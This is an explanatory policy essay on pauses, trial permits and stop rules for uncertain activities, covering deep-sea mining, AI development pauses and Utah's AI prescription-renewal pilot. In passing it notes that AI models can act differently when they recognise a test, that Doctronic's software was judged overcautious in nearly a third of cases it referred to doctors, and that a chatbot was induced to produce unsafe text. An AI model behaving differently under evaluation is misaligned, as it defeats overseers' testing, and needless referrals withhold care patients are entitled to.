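The argument for a long pause depends on q, which supporters of pauses rarely estimate. The ISA's experience gives some idea of q. Contractors still have no rules to mine under, so they have in effect been under a pause with no fixed end.

Many contractors have cut back their exploration and blame the lack of rules, the Commission's chair told the Council in July. All the contractors applying for extensions gave that reason, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026). They had a motive to, because a contractor qualifies for an extension by showing that poor economic conditions or circumstances beyond its control delayed it. Doubts about metal prices or raising money may have mattered as much. Whatever the cause, less exploration probably means fewer samples.

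The regulator also doesn't receive all the research that contractors do. The Commission complained that some contractors had withheld data because it was confidential or awaiting publication, and that studies of animals living in the water above the seabed were still limited.

Singh and colleagues think a pause could either slow research or speed it up. A ban would give companies little reason to pay for surveys, while a pause that ended when scientists had filled certain gaps might start a rush to fill them. The second prediction is plausible, since a company could budget for the work if it knew it needed ten cores from each of six sites over three years. The present delay doesn't test that prediction, because nobody has told the contractors what would end the delay.

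Supporters of a pause can also reply that public money could replace the contractors'. Singh and colleagues note that the EU has already promised substantial funding for independent deep-sea research. At the contractors' average of about $1.5 million per cruise, 20 cruises a year would cost $30 million. The ISA couldn't pay for them, because that is about as much as its secretariat's budget for 2027 and 2028 combined. Split among the 46 countries that want a pause, the cost would be about $650,000 each per year, which most could afford. But according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 49 ISA members were at least two years behind on their ordinary contributions in July. A government that wants a pause for the sake of science should commit the money when the pause begins.

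More funding won't answer every question, though. Measuring how much animal numbers vary naturally takes repeated surveys over several years, and money can't shorten that time. Even those surveys wouldn't show how the animals respond to years of settling mud, because nobody can observe that until someone disturbs the seabed. For questions of that kind, a pause on all activity leaves q close to zero, and the regulator would have to consider a trial permit.

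### When the applicant can go elsewhere

A pause offers no protection if the applicant goes to another regulator, as The Metals Company did with NOAA. The ISA lost an applicant, and applications outside its system overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that it had reserved for its own future mining arm, through which developing countries are meant to share in the industry.

The risk of displacement can be put into the earlier example. Suppose the regulator cares about harm wherever it occurs, and a pause has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the truth. If the applicant stays, the pause is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the applicant leaves for a laxer regulator, under which the chance of harm is 15 per cent, the activity is worth −2.5. With d as the chance that the applicant leaves, the pause is better than permission only when

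7.2 × (1 − d) − 2.5 × d > 5

so d has to be below about 23 per cent. A regulator that expects most applicants to leave may do more good by granting permits with strict conditions, provided that applicants would accept them.

But a company that leaves one regulator has to find another that will approve its project. Singh and colleagues expected that a pause in international waters might drive miners into national ones, but they also listed several countries where miners had met obstacles. Norway had put off its plans for seabed mining in December 2024, Mexico had refused an environmental permit, and court decisions had held up a project in New Zealand.

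In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat ready to take over. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Within days Uber sent its cars to Arizona, whose governor had invited the company and required no special permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended the company's testing. The crash might equally have happened under a Californian permit, but California's decision had moved the risk to people in another state without obviously reducing it.

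Uber could easily leave California because it needed roads to test on, and Arizona's would do. A company that wants to sell triage software to French hospitals can't do so with a permit from Arizona. A regulator generally has the most control when the customers, patients or roads an applicant needs are in the regulator's territory and hard to replace.

A country has much less control over the training of a general-purpose model. A developer can train one wherever it can get enough chips and electricity, and offer it over the internet. A large market such as the EU can keep the model out of its hospitals and banks. This would protect patients and borrowers there, but not companies that criminals attack from abroad using the model. A pause in one country does little to prevent harms that cross borders unless the other countries with leading developers join it.

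### Pausing AI development

Most public calls for an AI pause concern development rather than a single deployment. If a regulator refuses the triage system, the underlying model may still be used to write software and answer letters. A halt to training delays every later use of the next model, good and bad. It also covers dangers that arise before release, such as theft of a model's weights or misbehaviour by a model the developer uses internally. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction.

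Obtaining most deployment baselines does not require a pause in development. Doctors, for example, can count triage errors while companies continue to train models. A pause makes more sense for harms measured against what people could already do with existing tools, because each new release changes that baseline.

The best-known proposal for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced that it would comply. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched his own AI company that July.

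The same institute organised a shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. This prohibition is in effect a pause, since it would end once those conditions were met. The conditions are sensible but hard to apply, because nobody has said who would measure scientific agreement or how much of it would be enough.

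A law against superintelligence would also be hard to draft, because superintelligence does not exist yet. A law that covers only superintelligence may apply too late. Drafters could instead target the traits that might lead to it, but they would then have to decide which ordinary products the law covers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months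 apart.

A six-week pause at one company may slow the field by much less than six weeks, because nothing obliges its competitors to stop. But a pause meant to get work done is better judged by that work than by the time gained. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on building more capable models to projects that include alignment. The delay will have been worthwhile if they find a serious flaw before training starts, but will have achieved little if they still don't know by January whether the next model is any safer. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the company has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. But only Anthropic decides whether that progress is enough, and it has a lot of money at stake in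 starting on time.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a second measure, a 14-day pause before the company uses a new model internally to improve later ones. Two weeks is long enough to run some extra tests, but too short to reveal problems that appear only after months of use.

Anthropic has said that a pause would have to include other laboratories. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company suggested earlier in 2026 that the leading laboratories might slow down together if each could credibly show that it had done so. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. The reason for acting jointly is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, according to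 a summary, published by Fudan University, of a report proposing such a pause. This is the same displacement problem, but the work moves to a rival laboratory instead of another country.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism to Fortune (2026) in September, after an earlier round of temporary slowdowns. He wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions, and he wanted them to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

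### What a pause should state

Singh and colleagues say that the terms of any temporary halt must be specific enough for people to tell when to lift it. This is difficult because supporters of a pause often want it for different reasons. Some of the countries opposed to seabed mining are worried about gaps in the science. Others want the ISA to settle how to share the profits, or to become more open. If scientists completed the baseline, the first group might be ready to go ahead, but the others would not.

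A pause meant to be temporary can last for decades, as the one on commercial whaling has. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to halt commercial whaling, and undertook to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method of setting catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But the members couldn't agree on the inspection rules to go with it, and many opposed whaling regardless of the size of the stocks, so the halt is still in force. Norway, which had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan resumed it in 2019 after leaving the Commission. There are good reasons to ban whaling, but a government that wants a ban should ask for one rather than for a temporary pause, because if people come to expect that pauses never end, they will oppose even the useful ones.

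A well-written pause states which questions need answers, who will answer them, who will pay, and what ends it. Most of the examples above leave at least one of these open:

| | Question | Who answers it | Who pays | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic fishing agreement | Could the area support a sustainable fishery? | A joint scientific programme | The governments that signed | 16 years, unless the parties let it continue |
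| 2023 open letter | What safety protocols should laboratories share? | Laboratories and outside experts | Not settled | At least six months |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Is it safe, and does the public want it? | Nobody named | Not stated | Scientific agreement and public support |
| Anthropic's delay | Are security and alignment good enough for the next model? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's own satisfaction, in January at the earliest |

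The questions should be answerable during the pause. "Is deep-sea mining safe?" is too broad, but a research programme could be designed to answer "How much do animal numbers at these six sites vary over five years without mining?" The applicants should not do this research alone, for the same reasons that apply to any evidence they supply. Whoever does the research also needs a budget that doesn't depend on whether the applicants still expect to get a permit.

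A pause needs both a condition and a date for ending it. If there is only a condition, opponents can prolong the pause by never agreeing that the condition has been met, and an applicant can wait out a pause that has only a date. The regulator should also announce in advance what it will do if the date arrives without an answer, which the ISA's two-year rule did not make clear.

A regulator might set these terms for the triage system. No hospital may use AI triage before 1 September. By 1 July, senior doctors chosen by the regulator will re-rank 3,000 patients at six hospitals and report how many gravely ill people the nurses missed. The applicants will share the cost. The regulator will decide each application within 30 days of the report, using the doctors' figure as the baseline. If an applicant delays the report by withholding records, the regulator will reject its application. If the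 report is late for any other reason, the regulator may extend the pause once, by three months, and must then decide on the evidence it has.

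## Using a limited trial to gather the missing knowledge

During a pause, doctors could count the nurses' errors, but they couldn't learn how nurses would behave with the software. Nurses might trust it too much and stop looking twice at patients it rated as non-urgent, but nobody can find out without trying it. A regulator can let some nurses use the software under a trial permit, which allows limited use mainly to gather knowledge.

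The regulator designs a trial permit to answer a question. It allows only as much use as the answer requires, and the permit ends with the trial. The regulator may learn nothing from a small project with an ordinary permit, because it wasn't designed to answer one.

### Test mining and pilot mining

Delegates at the ISA use two terms for trials on the seabed. Test mining usually means trying out equipment under an exploration contract, as NORI did with its collector in 2022. Pilot mining is larger and closer to commercial conditions, and would take place after the ISA approved a plan to mine but before full production. The rules for both were unresolved in March 2026, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports progress on them in July.

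Delegates have disagreed about whether a company should have to run a test before it applies to mine or only after the ISA has approved its plan. If the test comes first, the Commission can judge the plan on the measured effects of a real machine instead of forecasts. But the company has to build that machine without knowing whether it will be allowed to mine, and investors may be unwilling to pay for it. A test after approval is easier to finance, and the machine will probably be closer to its final design. By then, though, the company holds a mining contract that the ISA can't easily change, so a bad result might lead only to minor adjustments.

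The earlier test is better for a regulator without a good baseline because a bad result can still lead to a refusal. The ISA could also require both a small test before the application and a pilot after approval, with a second decision before commercial production. This would work only if the original contract limited approval to the pilot.

The pilot's size is also a problem. A pilot at a tenth of commercial scale would mine about 40 square kilometres a year, 100 times the area disturbed in the 1979 test. Scientists would learn much more about how the mud settles than they would from a short test, but the company would permanently remove the nodules from an area two-thirds the size of Manhattan.

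The ISA's exploration regulations provide for paired zones to measure the effects of mining. Scientists track these effects in an impact reference zone, which is a representative area. Nobody may mine in a preservation reference zone, so scientists can use it to see how the sea floor changes by itself. A before-after-control-impact comparison needs both zones.

A contractor might choose a mining zone and a control zone that make its mine look harmless. To prevent this, the regulator could have the contractor propose two similar zones, and the regulator could then draw lots to decide which one may be mined. The contractor would gain nothing by proposing an unusual zone, because it wouldn't know which zone would become the control.

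Several pairs give much stronger evidence than one. If mining had no effect, the mined zone would still do worse than its partner about half the time. With five pairs, the chance that the mined zone would do worse in every pair is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

### Sandboxes and staged release

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The two agree on a plan, and at the end the authority writes a report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies with the law. The authority won't fine a company that follows the plan and its guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for harm to other people.

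The Act also lets companies test many high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An authority has to approve the test, but if it doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can generally go ahead.

Neither route expressly requires a baseline, so a company could test its triage software for six months and record the software's errors in detail without ever recording the nurses' errors.

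The safest trial of the triage system would have the software rate every patient without showing nurses the ratings. Senior doctors would then re-rank a sample of these patients, so the hospitals would learn both error rates without putting anyone at risk. This wouldn't show how nurses respond to the ratings, so a second stage would have to show them to some nurses.

Developers of general-purpose models sometimes use staged release, in which they give a model to a few users and widen access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which was mildly reassuring. But nobody had measured how much online spam or propaganda machines were writing before February, so a moderate increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

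### Drawing lots for who starts first

Early users are rarely typical. The hospitals that volunteer first for a triage system may have better computers and more enthusiastic staff. If they miss fewer patients than other hospitals, those advantages may be the reason rather than the software.

The regulator can avoid this problem by choosing the order at random. Suppose 12 hospitals want the system. All of them count missed patients for three months. Then the regulator draws lots, and six start at once while the other six wait for half a year. The results, in missed patients per 1,000, might be:

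| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at once | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Still waiting | 12 | 15 | +3 |

The better estimate is that the system prevented 6 misses per 1,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of only 3, because it would not account for the waiting hospitals getting worse over the same months, perhaps because of a flu epidemic.

The waiting hospitals provide a baseline. If all 12 had started on the same day, nobody could have found out how the nurses would have coped with that epidemic on their own. The comparison lasts only while some hospitals are still waiting, so the regulator has to decide what to measure before the first one starts.

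Drawing lots to decide who goes first often adds little delay, because few organisations can introduce something everywhere at once. When Mexico launched a programme of payments to poor families in the late 1990s, officials randomly chose 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait until the end of 1999. Researchers could then compare school attendance in the two groups, and nobody lost a place in the programme for the sake of the research.

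Randomising whole hospitals gives less information than randomising patients, because patients in the same hospital share the same staff, equipment and neighbourhood. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients per hospital, and r measures how alike patients in the same hospital are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 patients in each of 12 hospitals and an r of only 0.01, the 12,000 patients are worth about 1,100 independent ones. If the same number were spread over 24 hospitals, they would be worth about 2,000. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore recruit more hospitals instead of counting more patients in each.

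### The rule of three

Many trials end with no serious harm at all. The upper limit of about 3/n for such a record, mentioned earlier, comes from a short calculation. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

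(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So np is about 3, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a trial needs about 300,000 uses without an event. A single event raises the number needed by more than half:

| Rate to rule out | Uses needed with no event | Uses needed with one event |
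|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

If reviewers notice only half of the harmful events, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n. The rule also assumes that the trial resembles later use, so a thousand easy cases are weak evidence about hard ones.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system, run by the health technology company Doctronic, renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs a medicine label, and the software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start new medicines, change doses or renew controlled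 drugs.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted permission by agreeing to suspend some licensing rules. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title, was to run for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either side could end it at any time. Doctronic must report monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the software.

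Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement is less demanding. Doctors must approve the software's decisions for the first 250 patients in total before anything goes to a pharmacy. They then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and later a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures of 250 and 1,000 patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, however, doctors will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase. This would greatly weaken the evidence:

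| Patients reviewed | Number | Upper limit on the error rate if doctors find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 250 | 1.2% |
| Phase one and 10% of phase two | 350 | 0.86% |
| All of phases one and two | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Drug classes matter because some medicines are much more dangerous than others. The programme covers 191 medicines, including vitamin C and melatonin as well as blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats. 250 patients is little more than one per medicine. If ten of them took blood thinners and the software made no mistakes, its error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26 per cent. The version that Medical Economics described would have been a much better trial.

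### What the first five months showed

The state published early results in May. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor approved most of the rest, so at least one doctor approved 97 per cent of them. The software sent the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who thought this was overcautious in nearly a third of them.

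These figures don't show that 9 per cent of the renewals were mistakes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the first doctor disagreed because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah reported that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk.

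The 97 per cent figure is higher than it should be. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this check could only raise the figure. A second review of the approved renewals would presumably have questioned some of them. Also, the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

A more serious weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem and the software didn't ask, the doctor wouldn't know about it either and could agree with the software's mistake. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing medical records. It compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians routinely have when they renew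 prescriptions. That comparison is fair, since clinicians often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, but it doesn't show how often the software or the clinicians make mistakes.

The sample was also small. The state didn't publish the number of cases, but the pilot was still in phase one, so at most 250 patients had taken part. If each had asked for one renewal, the software would have recommended about 180, including about five that neither doctor would have approved. With so few cases, the long-run share of such recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent.

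### Whether 250 patients are enough

Even if the doctors had found no errors in the first 250 patients, the true error rate could be about 1.2 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often clinicians make mistakes, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to count errors in ordinary renewals in Utah.

One of the better estimates comes from England, where Anthony Avery and colleagues checked 6,048 prescriptions from general practices and found a prescribing or monitoring error in about 1 in 20 and a severe error in about 1 in 550. A clean record in 250 patients would suggest that the software's overall error rate is below 1 in 20. But showing that its severe errors are rarer than 1 in 550 would take about 1,650 patients without one, and even a perfect record in both of Utah's intensive phases would fall short of that. The English figures are only a rough guide, because they include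 new prescriptions and riskier medicines, and Avery's team looked at the patients' full records.

So a trial of 250 patients is enough to expose a bad system and to justify moving to a stage in which doctors check every decision soon after the software makes it. Letting the software handle blood thinners unsupervised would require more evidence.

The agreement also lists what to measure but not what result would count as a pass. Utah did better in a later pilot with another company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. If the state measured agreement in the same way, either of Doctronic's figures, 91 or 97 per cent, would have failed the first test. A pass mark still leaves some uncertainty, because a system that doctors agree with only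 97 per cent of the time in the long run would pass Legion's first test by luck about one time in eight.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it hadn't been consulted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and described such pilot agreements as "a controlled test". The refusal was reasonable for phase one. But the test was controlled only in the sense that it was supervised, because Utah had no control group of patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

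It could have created one by randomly assigning willing patients to the software or to a doctor. That would also have helped to measure the benefits. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of these because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Doctronic's main argument for its service is that people who can't easily renew a prescription may stop taking their medicine. Testing that argument requires knowing how many patients run out of medicine without the software.

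Researchers at the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's chatbot to produce unsafe text. Doctronic told MedCity News (2026) that such text could not authorise a prescription.

The evidence from a trial also covers only the version of the system that was tested. After seeing how often doctors thought the software was overcautious, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Another founder hopes to add more medicines, such as the injectable drugs the company left out of the first list. Both changes might help patients, but the reviews of the older, more cautious version would then be weaker evidence about the new one. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, calls this danger "scope creep". A sensible rule would restart the count of reviewed patients for any class of medicine that a change affects.

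Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment. By October it included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, warned in an Associated Press (2026) report that companies might benefit in the short term from letting the technology "go beyond the evidence" but could lose public trust.

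### Harm that a trial can miss

Even a well-run trial is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If Utah's pilot continued at 250 patients every seven months, it would take about 700 years to reach 300,000 patients. Later phases should be much faster, but software errors also tend to cluster. A faulty update could cause the same mistake for thousands of patients in one morning, whereas a tired doctor's mistake may affect only one. The rule of three assumes independent events, so a long clean record before the update would not show that the update was safe.

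Some harm appears too slowly for the pilot to detect. The medical board warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Suppose that 4 per cent of patients come to need a different medicine each year. In five months, that would be about four people out of 250, and their health might not get noticeably worse until after the pilot ends. The agreement offers some protection by limiting how many times patients can renew before they have to see a clinician. But the pilot can't show whether that limit is low enough unless someone follows the patients for several years.

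Other effects appear only when many people use a system. A patient who calls a clinic to renew a prescription may mention a new pain, and the doctor may notice something serious. No clinic will see a difference if 250 people in Utah stop making those calls, but if most patients stop, doctors may find some diseases later, and clinics may cut the staff who used to answer the phone. Narrow test tracks on the seabed also can't reveal effects that appear only when mining is widespread.

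People also behave differently when they know they are part of a trial. Doctronic has to tell pharmacists which renewals came from its AI, and pharmacists may check those more carefully than others while the system is new. A doctor is probably more alert when reviewing the first 250 cases than when reviewing the ten-thousandth. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

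A trial mostly detects the harms its designers chose to count. Casper and colleagues point out that language models can fairly easily be trained not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but still show subtler biases in how they describe that group. A trial that counted only hostile statements would miss these biases. To reduce this risk, the regulator can ask people who expect to be harmed what they would measure, and keep enough records to investigate complaints that nobody anticipated.

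### When the trial itself is too dangerous

A small trial is usually safer than full permission because it exposes fewer people, but some harms don't shrink with the size of the trial. Take the earlier example of an activity with a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 150. Suppose that the regulator allows 1 per cent of the activity in the first period, which gives a benefit of 0.1, and that this is enough to reveal the truth. If the activity is harmless, the regulator permits all of it in the second period. If s is the share of the full loss that the trial could cause, the trial is worth

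0.1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 × s = 9.1 − 15s

If the harm shrinks in proportion to the trial, s is 0.01 and the trial is worth 8.95, compared with 5 for permitting everything at once. If even a tiny trial could cause the whole loss, s is 1 and the trial is worth −5.9, which is worse than refusing. The trial is better than full permission only if s is below about 0.27.

A regulator can decide whether to allow a trial by considering its worst plausible outcome. If the regulator would refuse a full permit because of a loss that large, it should refuse the trial too.

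| Trial | Worst plausible loss | Can the regulator contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software running silently | A leak of patients' data | Yes, with ordinary security |
| Utah's first phase | Serious harm to a few patients whose doctors missed an error | Mostly, because a doctor checks each renewal first |
| A pilot mine of 40 square kilometres | Permanent loss of habitat, and perhaps of species that live nowhere else | Only partly, because mud drifts and nodules don't grow back |
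| Publishing a powerful model's weights for six months | The same misuse as permanent publication | No, because nobody can recall the copies |

The pilot mine is the hardest of these to judge. Without a baseline survey of the surrounding region, a company can't tell whether any species live only in the pilot area, so it can't show that its pilot is safe enough to run. It should do that survey first.

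A regulator should also accept less risk in a trial when the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to take part. Patients in Utah agree to use the software and can ask for a doctor at any time. But if a developer gives a few customers a model that can break into computer networks, the people whose networks those customers attack haven't consented to the trial.

When a trial fails the test, researchers can sometimes study a harmless substitute. The novices in the 2026 biology trial practised on safe laboratory tasks, and developers can test a model's hacking skills on isolated computers. The results are less conclusive, because success on a substitute doesn't prove that someone could do the real task. But a test on an isolated network harms nobody even if it fails, and the regulator can repeat it with every new model.

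## Setting conditions for monitoring, stopping and paying for harm

Safe substitutes and small trials can't show everything that will happen in ordinary use, so a regulator may later discover that it was wrong to grant a permit. The permit's conditions will largely determine how soon the regulator finds out, whether it can stop the activity, and who pays for the damage.

### What adaptive management needs

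Ecologists developed adaptive management in the 1970s for fisheries and forests, where officials had to decide how much to catch or fell before they understood how ecosystems would respond. Managers predict what an activity will do, measure what it does, and change the rules if the prediction was wrong. The American officials who promised to "pause, reassess, pivot" were defending this method. Erik Noble of NOAA told Thomas that the agency's speed was not a way to avoid thinking about the environment: "This industry doesn't exist yet, so we are in the mode of asking." His defence is reasonable for questions that only mining can answer.

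Critics object less to the theory of adaptive management than to how agencies practise it. In a 2010 review of American court cases, the law professors J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman found that agencies often practised a diluted version, in which they promised to monitor and respond but didn't commit to any particular response to any particular result.

New Zealand's Supreme Court set out a stricter version in a 2014 case about salmon farms. It looked for good baseline information, effective monitoring, limits that trigger action before the damage becomes too great, and effects that can be remedied before they become irreversible. A regulator without a baseline lacks the first of these, though a comparison group can sometimes fill the gap. The regulator also needs the legal and practical power to stop the activity.

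| Requirement | Seabed mine | Triage software | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal that arrives in time | Sensors detect mud quickly, but counting animals takes months | Monthly, if doctors re-rank a sample of patients | Weak, because the developer can't see how people use their copies |
| A limit fixed beforehand | The ISA is still working on it | Possible before the first patient | Possible only for tests before release |
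| Power to stop | Good for serious harm, poor for lesser harm | Good | None |
| Damage that someone can repair | Not on the mined ground | Later patients are safe, but not those already harmed | Rarely |

Delay is especially harmful on the seabed. A company that mines 400 square kilometres a year would mine another 300 while biologists spent nine months sorting and counting animals. Officials could then protect only the ground that the company had not yet reached.

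### The ISA's search for limits

A stop rule is a measured limit, set in advance, at which the operator must reduce or halt the activity. In November 2022 the Council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) decided to develop binding limits for seabed mining, including early warning levels. An expert group led by members of the ISA's Legal and Technical Commission published its draft report, *Development of environmental threshold values*, in August 2026.

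The group divides the area around a mine into three zones. Damage in the zone of high impact, usually the mined ground and its immediate surroundings, is severe and may be permanent. In the zone of moderate impact, the damage is clear but reversible. Farther out, in the zone of influence, instruments may detect a change, but animals should show little or no effect. Limits on mud or metals therefore control how far the damage spreads, but governments can protect the ground under the machine only by restricting where companies mine.

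The group found very different amounts of evidence for the pressures it studied:

| Pressure | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic metals | In the mud plume from GSR's collector trial, most dissolved metals stayed within their natural range, while iron, manganese and cobalt reached up to four or five times background levels | The group found only three relevant studies of animals from deep-sea plains |
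| Mud in the water and on the sea floor | Experiments relate the amount of suspended mud to harm in sponges and corals | Few data on other animals or on long exposure |
| Noise | Scientists have limits for hearing damage in marine mammals, and some for fish | Little is known about invertebrates or the noise of a full-scale mine |
| Light | Bright lamps can permanently blind some deep-sea animals | No established limits for the deep sea |

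The group concluded that scientists don't yet know enough to derive limits for metals from biological effects. It wanted more experiments before anyone set general limits for mud. It suggested starting with working rules for light, such as using dimmer or red lamps where possible.

Governments had anticipated some of this in July. The African Group asked for action levels tied to mandatory responses, including suspension of mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Brazil worried that there was too little science to define some of the limits and wanted a precautionary approach in those cases. Ireland also wanted limits for habitat loss and biodiversity, which are closer to what most people want to protect, but it acknowledged that missing data made them difficult to set.

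Public consultation on the draft closed on 2 November, the deadline given on the International Seabed Authority (ISA) web page *Development of Environmental Threshold Values*. In July, the Commission's chair told the ISA that the Commission expects to send recommendations to the Council during the 2027 session.

### Setting a provisional limit

The expert group considered two stopgaps for metals, and its members disagreed about which was better. One is to borrow an absolute limit from elsewhere, such as the Australian and New Zealand guidelines for coastal water. A borrowed limit is quick to adopt but may not suit local conditions. Natural copper concentrations in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone exceed the strictest value in a draft update of those guidelines, so a mine held to that value would be in breach from the start.

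The other stopgap uses whatever local data exist:

limit = mean + n × standard deviation

The idea is to act when a measurement lies more than n standard deviations from its natural mean. But the group could find no scientific basis for choosing n, and the choice can determine whether the rule is triggered. At NORI's test site, a harmful change would be a fall in the number of animals, so the limit is the mean minus n standard deviations. Just before the trial, the mean was 168 animals per square metre and the standard deviation was about 36. Afterwards, the mining machine's tracks held 106 animals per square metre. With n set at 2, the limit is 96, so driving the machine over the site would not have triggered the rule, but with n set at 1, the limit is 132 and it would have.

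This calculation is crude, because an average of several cores varies less than single cores do, and a limit that allowed for this would be tighter. Still, it shows that companies have an incentive to survey carelessly, since a careless survey usually has a larger standard deviation and so gives the company a more lenient limit.

An unexposed comparison group avoids much of this trouble. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, lots decide which six hospitals start using triage software and which six wait. Each month senior doctors re-rank 1,000 patients from each group. If the nurses and software together miss a gravely ill patients, and the nurses working alone miss b, the regulator calculates

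score = (a − b) / √(a + b)

The lowest limit is roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce. The regulator can therefore set its limits on the first day, without knowing how many patients nurses usually miss.

| Level | Score | Required response | False alarms, if the software is no worse than the nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Above 1 | Doctors re-rank a larger sample within two weeks, and the company looks for recent changes | About 1 month in 6 |
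| Reduction | Above 2 | A nurse rates every patient first, and the software may only move patients up the queue | About 1 month in 40 |
| Halt | Above 3 | The hospitals switch the software off until the regulator agrees to a restart | About 1 month in 700 |

Warnings will be common even with good software, so responding to them must place little burden on the hospitals. If the hospitals had to switch the software off at every warning, they would almost certainly have to switch it off within a year, and they would soon press for a weaker rule.

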